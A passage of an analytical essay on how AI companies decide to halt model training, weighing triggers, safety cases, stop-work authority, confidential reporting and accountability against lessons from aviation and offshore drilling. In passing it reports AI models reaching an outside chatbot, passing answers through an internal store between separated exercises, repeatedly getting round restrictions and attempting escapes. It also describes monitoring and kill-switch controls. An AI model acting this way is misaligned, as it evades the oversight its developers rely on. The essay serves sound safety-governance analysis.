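The September halt is harder to explain by blame alone. The model's access to the internet was limited and OpenAI contained it, so the event was closer to a near miss than to the July attack, but the response was broader. Perhaps the attack had taught OpenAI's managers that such events were dangerous. Or perhaps, with a senator and a federal agency watching, a second incident without a halt had become much harder to defend. Either change would have lowered the company's threshold for a halt in the same month,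 so the timing doesn't show which was responsible.

Comparing public with private incidents would help to separate them. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it has announced far fewer halts. Many of these incidents came to light in a review of past activity, when it was too late to stop them, so the difference doesn't show that the company ignores incidents the public doesn't hear about.

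The halts of work already under way were short, lasting between 11 days and several weeks. OpenAI's September halt ended after repairs, but OpenAI set the conditions for restarting, decided that it had met them and told nobody for three weeks. The longest halt held back Mythos.

The order of events gives little support to the third prediction. OpenAI halted alone in August, before Pachocki's September essay, although he had signed the open letter in July. Anthropic had held back Mythos and paused some training environments before Amodei called for a joint slowdown. But its largest public sacrifice came after that call, and that delay lasts only as long as the company thinks necessary. Leaders seem willing to halt alone when the halt is brief or concerns one product, and to ask others to join when it would be long.

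It is too early to judge the last prediction on the 2026 halts, because no quiet period has followed them. Critics dismissed the November delay on the day it was announced, as others had dismissed GPT-2 in the week of its announcement in 2019. Both groups questioned the motive before anyone could have drawn a lesson from the absence of a disaster. The preparedness paradox can't explain why the suspicion arose. At most it explains why the suspicion persists, since there was no disaster in 2019 to make GPT-2's critics reconsider.

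## Rules that change who is blamed and what is learned

In 2026 the leaders of AI companies decided for themselves when to halt, when to restart and how much to tell the public, which left outsiders guessing at their motives. Rules made before an alarm can change these leaders' incentives. In the personal threshold, a / (a + b + r), a rule can lower *a*, the blame for a needless halt, or raise *b*, the blame for a disaster after a decision to continue. It can also help people learn whether a halt was needed, so that a leader who was right to halt can get the credit, *r*. Car makers, airlines and oil companies have used such rules for decades.

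### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that calls for a halt. When a manager halts because a test result crossed a published line, critics have less reason to dismiss the decision as panic or publicity-seeking, because the manager was following a rule. Carrying on past the line breaks that rule, and any later inquiry will notice. In the earlier invented example, a trigger that cut *a* from 20 to 5 and raised *b* from 100 to 200 would lower the personal threshold from 13.3 to 2.1 percent.

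AI developers have been writing triggers into their safety policies since 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, let the company continue developing a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was below "critical". OpenAI also promised to forecast how risks would grow, to give itself time to prepare.

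Companies can rewrite the triggers they set for themselves. METR notes that they may update their policies as they learn more, and OpenAI reserves that right in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Updates make sense because a line drawn in 2023 may measure the wrong thing by 2026. But a company is most likely to find fault with a line when a valuable model is about to cross it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety rules, eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached the critical level. It was tightening its security at the time, so the rewrite isn't evidence of bad faith. Anthropic, by contrast, loosened a rule when it withdrew its pledge to pause. If changes took effect only after several months, or only with an outsider's consent, companies could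 still learn from experience with most of the temptation to weaken a rule for a valuable model removed.

A trigger also needs a measurement that people trust. In November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the company's published figures because they come from its internal code.

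Even a good trigger fails if nobody acts on it. When one of OpenAI's research models reached an outside chatbot in September, the monitoring system raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the automatic stop failed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's August rule required them to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That rule covered all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), so it presumably covered this run. Some staff apparently took the failure of the automatic stop as a sign that they didn't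 need to act, much as managers near Piper Alpha waited for an order that never came.

### Making the developer justify continuing

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second halt, called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required safety cases for offshore installations since the inquiry into Piper Alpha.

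This reverses the default, so the run stops unless someone signs an approval. If a disaster follows, that person's name is on the document. An official who waits does not have to justify waiting, so *a* falls towards zero while *b* rises.

Under the OpenAI procedure Bu describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague not involved in the team's argument looks for flaws in the safety case, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new security hole undermines the case, staff start a plan to pause every run that relied on the case. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning and not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.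 By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

If the halt threshold is a 1 percent chance of disaster, the developer's safety case has to argue that the chance is lower than that. A record of past runs won't settle it, because ruling out a 1 percent risk with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 runs without a disaster, and ruling out a 0.02 percent risk would take about 15,000. Each generation of models also differs from the one before, which is why OpenAI doubts that its safety cases can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Developers therefore have to argue from how the safeguards work, and reviewers have to judge arguments that may be persuasive but wrong.

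In OpenAI's version, the reviewers also work for the company that wants the run. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well, so that no single level of management holds all the power. Extra vetoes would also block more sound runs. Suppose each reviewer would block a dangerous run half the time and a sound run one time in ten, independently of the others. Three reviewers would then block 88 percent of dangerous runs and 27 percent of sound ones, and six would block 98 percent of dangerous runs and 47 percent of sound ones. People who answer to the same chief executive won't judge independently, so adding them would raise both percentages by less than this.

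OpenAI already applies a reversed default on a small scale. In November it introduced Control Room, a central service that must authorise each research job before a model can produce output for it. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, and that the service can cut off a job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this arrangement already applied to frontier research and was due to spread to the rest within days. Control Room would have dealt with the technical part of September's failure, but a person or a monitor still has to give the order to stop.

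### Workers who can stop the line

At Toyota's car plants, a worker who sees a fault can pull a cord that summons a team leader. The line stops only if they haven't fixed the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. Pulling the cord is therefore an ordinary part of the job, and most pulls cost the company very little. Stop-work authority of this kind lowers *a* for the people closest to the danger.

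American regulators have required something similar offshore since 2013. Operators must let every worker stop a job that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and a designated person decides when work resumes. But workers don't always use this authority. Those on Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people, already had it under company policy. Nobody used it to stop the job on the evening of the explosion, although a pressure test had given abnormal readings. Good figures on how often offshore workers stop jobs are scarce, and a low count could mean either that the work was safe or that workers were afraid to stop it.

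DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees could advise but had no power to halt work. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2023 rules, had proposed a "big red button" that would let any of four groups halt work in an emergency. It compared those groups to the engineers who objected to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and had no veto.

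Whether workers use such a button will depend on what they have seen happen to colleagues. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of passing sensitive information to an outside review group and others without following procedure. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, they wrote to the board that they had acted within their duties and that the dismissals were terrible for those who remained. The company says it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Both accounts could be partly true, but an employee deciding whether to raise an alarm has to guess which one applies.

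### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

The American response was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes the names. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days will usually escape a fine or suspension, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates the causes of accidents. It can't punish anyone, and courts don't admit its conclusions about cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Witnesses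 have less reason to protect themselves than they would in front of a prosecutor, though they still have some.

Confidential reporting mainly makes near misses visible and doesn't halt anything. American pilots used confidential reports in late 2018 to complain about the 737 MAX and its manual, and the aircraft kept flying until after the second crash. Because the reports are voluntary, nobody can tell from them how common a problem is.

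OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected incident for review. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* adds that the company will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger cases can take longer. In one of the first six incidents, models used an internal store of software as a message board, passing answers between training exercises that were supposed to be separate.

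Under its September guidelines, the company would investigate its own serious incidents and publish the causes. The guidelines also make the leader of a training run answerable for its safety case and its incidents in performance reviews. That usefully raises *b*, but it also gives the leader a reason to play down incidents. Aviation avoids some of this by separating the people who find the cause from those who decide the penalty. thezvi objects that the guidelines don't count an attempted escape as an incident if the safeguards stop it. Counting such attempts would record the kind of close call that United kept to itself.

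### Judging the decision instead of the result

When a halt works, people can see what it cost but not the harm it prevented, so a board that judged a chief executive only on results would discourage even good halts. It could instead practise process accountability, which means judging how the executive decided, including what evidence they sought, whom they consulted and whether they compared the costs.

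This protects a leader who had good reasons and was unlucky, whether they halted or continued. If it halves both *a* and *b* in the example and leaves *r* at 30, the personal threshold falls only from 13.3 to 11.1 percent. The hope is that the leader will think better, whatever threshold they use.

Experiments on accountability, which Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed in 1999, tend to favour process accountability over outcome accountability (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, 2014). Participants who had to explain their reasoning were less likely than those who answered for results to keep investing in a failing course because of what they had already spent, and their probability estimates were more accurate. Both effects would help someone deciding whether to stop an expensive training run.

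The benefits of accountability depend on conditions that chief executives rarely meet. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. People think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and if they aren't under pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested a similar model in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), in which people who know what their audience thinks shift towards that view, and people who have committed themselves put their effort into defending the commitment. A chief executive who has announced a launch date to investors knows what they expect and has already made a commitment.

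The laboratory results may not carry over to companies either. Patil and colleagues point out that experimenters usually didn't tell participants what counted as a good procedure, so participants had to think. Companies do tell their staff, who can then follow the approved steps without thinking. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), found that process accountability improved judgment in simple tasks but not in complex ones. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising staff in a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise whatever information was acceptable to the people they answered to.

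In the longest test, people judged by their results forecast more accurately than people judged by their reasoning. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament in which 1,850 volunteers were randomly assigned to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning or both. They forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored them from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). Those who answered for accuracy scored 0.28, those who answered for both 0.30 and those who answered for their reasoning 0.33. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the right answer a 63 percent chance scores 0.28, and one who gives it 59 percent scores 0.33. A separate group that answered for nothing scored 0.41, but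 its members had joined by a different route and were untrained, so that comparison is weaker. People who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

The tournament questions all had answers, which made accuracy easy to reward. When a company halts, nobody learns whether a disaster would have followed if it hadn't, so on that question a board can judge only the process. But a halt also raises many smaller questions that do have answers, such as whether testers will break out of a system within ten days, and a board could hold its staff accountable for the accuracy of those forecasts.

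### Handing the decision to someone else

If a regulator orders a halt, the executive doesn't have to take the blame for it, and if the order covers every company, the loss k from halting alone disappears. This is presumably part of why such rules attract AI companies. Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Altman and Brockman also argue that common standards would spare cautious companies a competitive disadvantage, but they leave open how the standards would be enforced and what governments would do.

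Outside bodies have their own incentives. Regulators who approve products tend to fear a visible victim more than an invisible one, as the debate over drug approval showed. Elected officials may have the opposite problem, since they can gain from attacking an unpopular company whether or not a halt is needed. In September Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to stop the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails. thezvi thinks the attorney general was conflating several complaints. Most of the people who would lose from such an order live outside Florida and can't vote the attorney general out.

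Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Its staff would understand the technology, which a court may not, but all three companies profit from continuing to develop it. A committee inside one company is even closer to both the technology and the profits. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that OpenAI turned its safety committee into an independent board committee in 2024, with the power to delay releases. That power wouldn't have covered the July attack, which came from a test of unreleased models.

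### Evidence of a disaster that never happened

None of these rules removes the preparedness paradox. In a survey about disaster spending, telling Americans that prevention pays had only a modest effect, so a company that halts a technology needs to give outsiders something they can check.

The company can start by writing down forecasts before the halt. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give the Year 2000 computer warnings as a much-debated example of forecasts that may look wrong only because people acted on them. They also ask how anyone can score a forecast that assumed one policy when leaders chose another. A forecast of disaster if training continues is hard to score once training stops, so the company should also forecast what the halt will reveal, for example by giving a 70 percent chance that testers will find a way out. The dissents that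 OpenAI wants for each training run would include a risk estimate from someone outside the team, and they would be a useful record if the company dated and kept them.

Testing the halted system provides the answers, as it did in September, and OpenAI says it now runs such escape tests continually. These tests carry their own risk, since the attack on Hugging Face began as a test of hacking ability. The September guidelines also recommend keeping unalterable records of what agents did, so that investigators can later reconstruct what a model was doing when staff stopped it.

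Publishing the findings can attract blame. OpenAI stopped using an internal model because it kept getting round its restrictions, and published a candid account of what the model had done. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company kept the account off its official social media feed for fear that it would look like hype. Outside investigators could publish the same facts and attract less suspicion, provided they had access to the raw records and the company couldn't choose which ones they saw.

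The remaining method is to compare the company with others that carried on. If the danger was real, the others should have had more trouble during the same weeks. This comparison is nearly useless for serious incidents when the halt is short. A company that doesn't halt and has a serious incident every three months on average would still get through any given 11 days without one about 89 percent of the time. Blocked escape attempts may be common enough to compare, but only if companies define them in the same way and look equally hard for them, since the most vigilant company will otherwise appear to be the most dangerous.

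### Too many halts

One objection to these rules is that leaders who face no penalty for halting will halt too often. Tetlock and Mellers make a related point about intelligence analysts, that more accountability may only change which mistakes they are willing to make, without making them better at telling real threats from harmless ones.

In an invented example, 20 out of 1,000 decisions each come before a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000. A halt causes a loss of 10 and always prevents the disaster.

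| Policy | Disasters prevented | Needless halts | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Halt on an alarm that catches 90 percent of dangers and goes off in 10 percent of harmless cases | 18 | 98 | 3,160 |
| Make the alarm more sensitive, so that it catches everything and goes off in 40 percent of harmless cases | 20 | 392 | 4,120 |
| Improve the alarm, so that it catches 95 percent and goes off in 5 percent of harmless cases | 19 | 49 | 1,680 |
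| Always halt | 20 | 980 | 10,000 |

The more sensitive alarm prevents two more disasters than the original but does more harm overall. Rules that only lower *a* or raise *b* push leaders toward a more sensitive alarm, which helps a company that never halts and hurts one that already halts at about the right point. Testing and reporting can improve the alarm, so they are the safer choice when nobody knows which kind of company is involved.

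The other rules can include limits of their own:

| Rule | What would limit needless halts |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Trials of how often it goes off on systems known to be harmless |
| Safety-case requirement | A stated probability that counts as safe enough, and a deadline for reviewers |
| Stop-work authority | A stop that lapses within hours unless someone senior confirms it |
| Process accountability | Reviewers who examine decisions to halt as closely as decisions to continue |
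| Outside body | A duty to publish the estimated cost of each halt it orders |

The larger the halt a rule allows, the more limits the rule needs. Pausing one research job for an hour loses so little work that hundreds of false alarms may be acceptable, as they are on Toyota's line. Halting a whole training programme for several months loses far more. To judge whether OpenAI's rules stop too much work or too little, we would need to know how often Control Room ends a job and how often the alert was false. The company hasn't published either figure, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.
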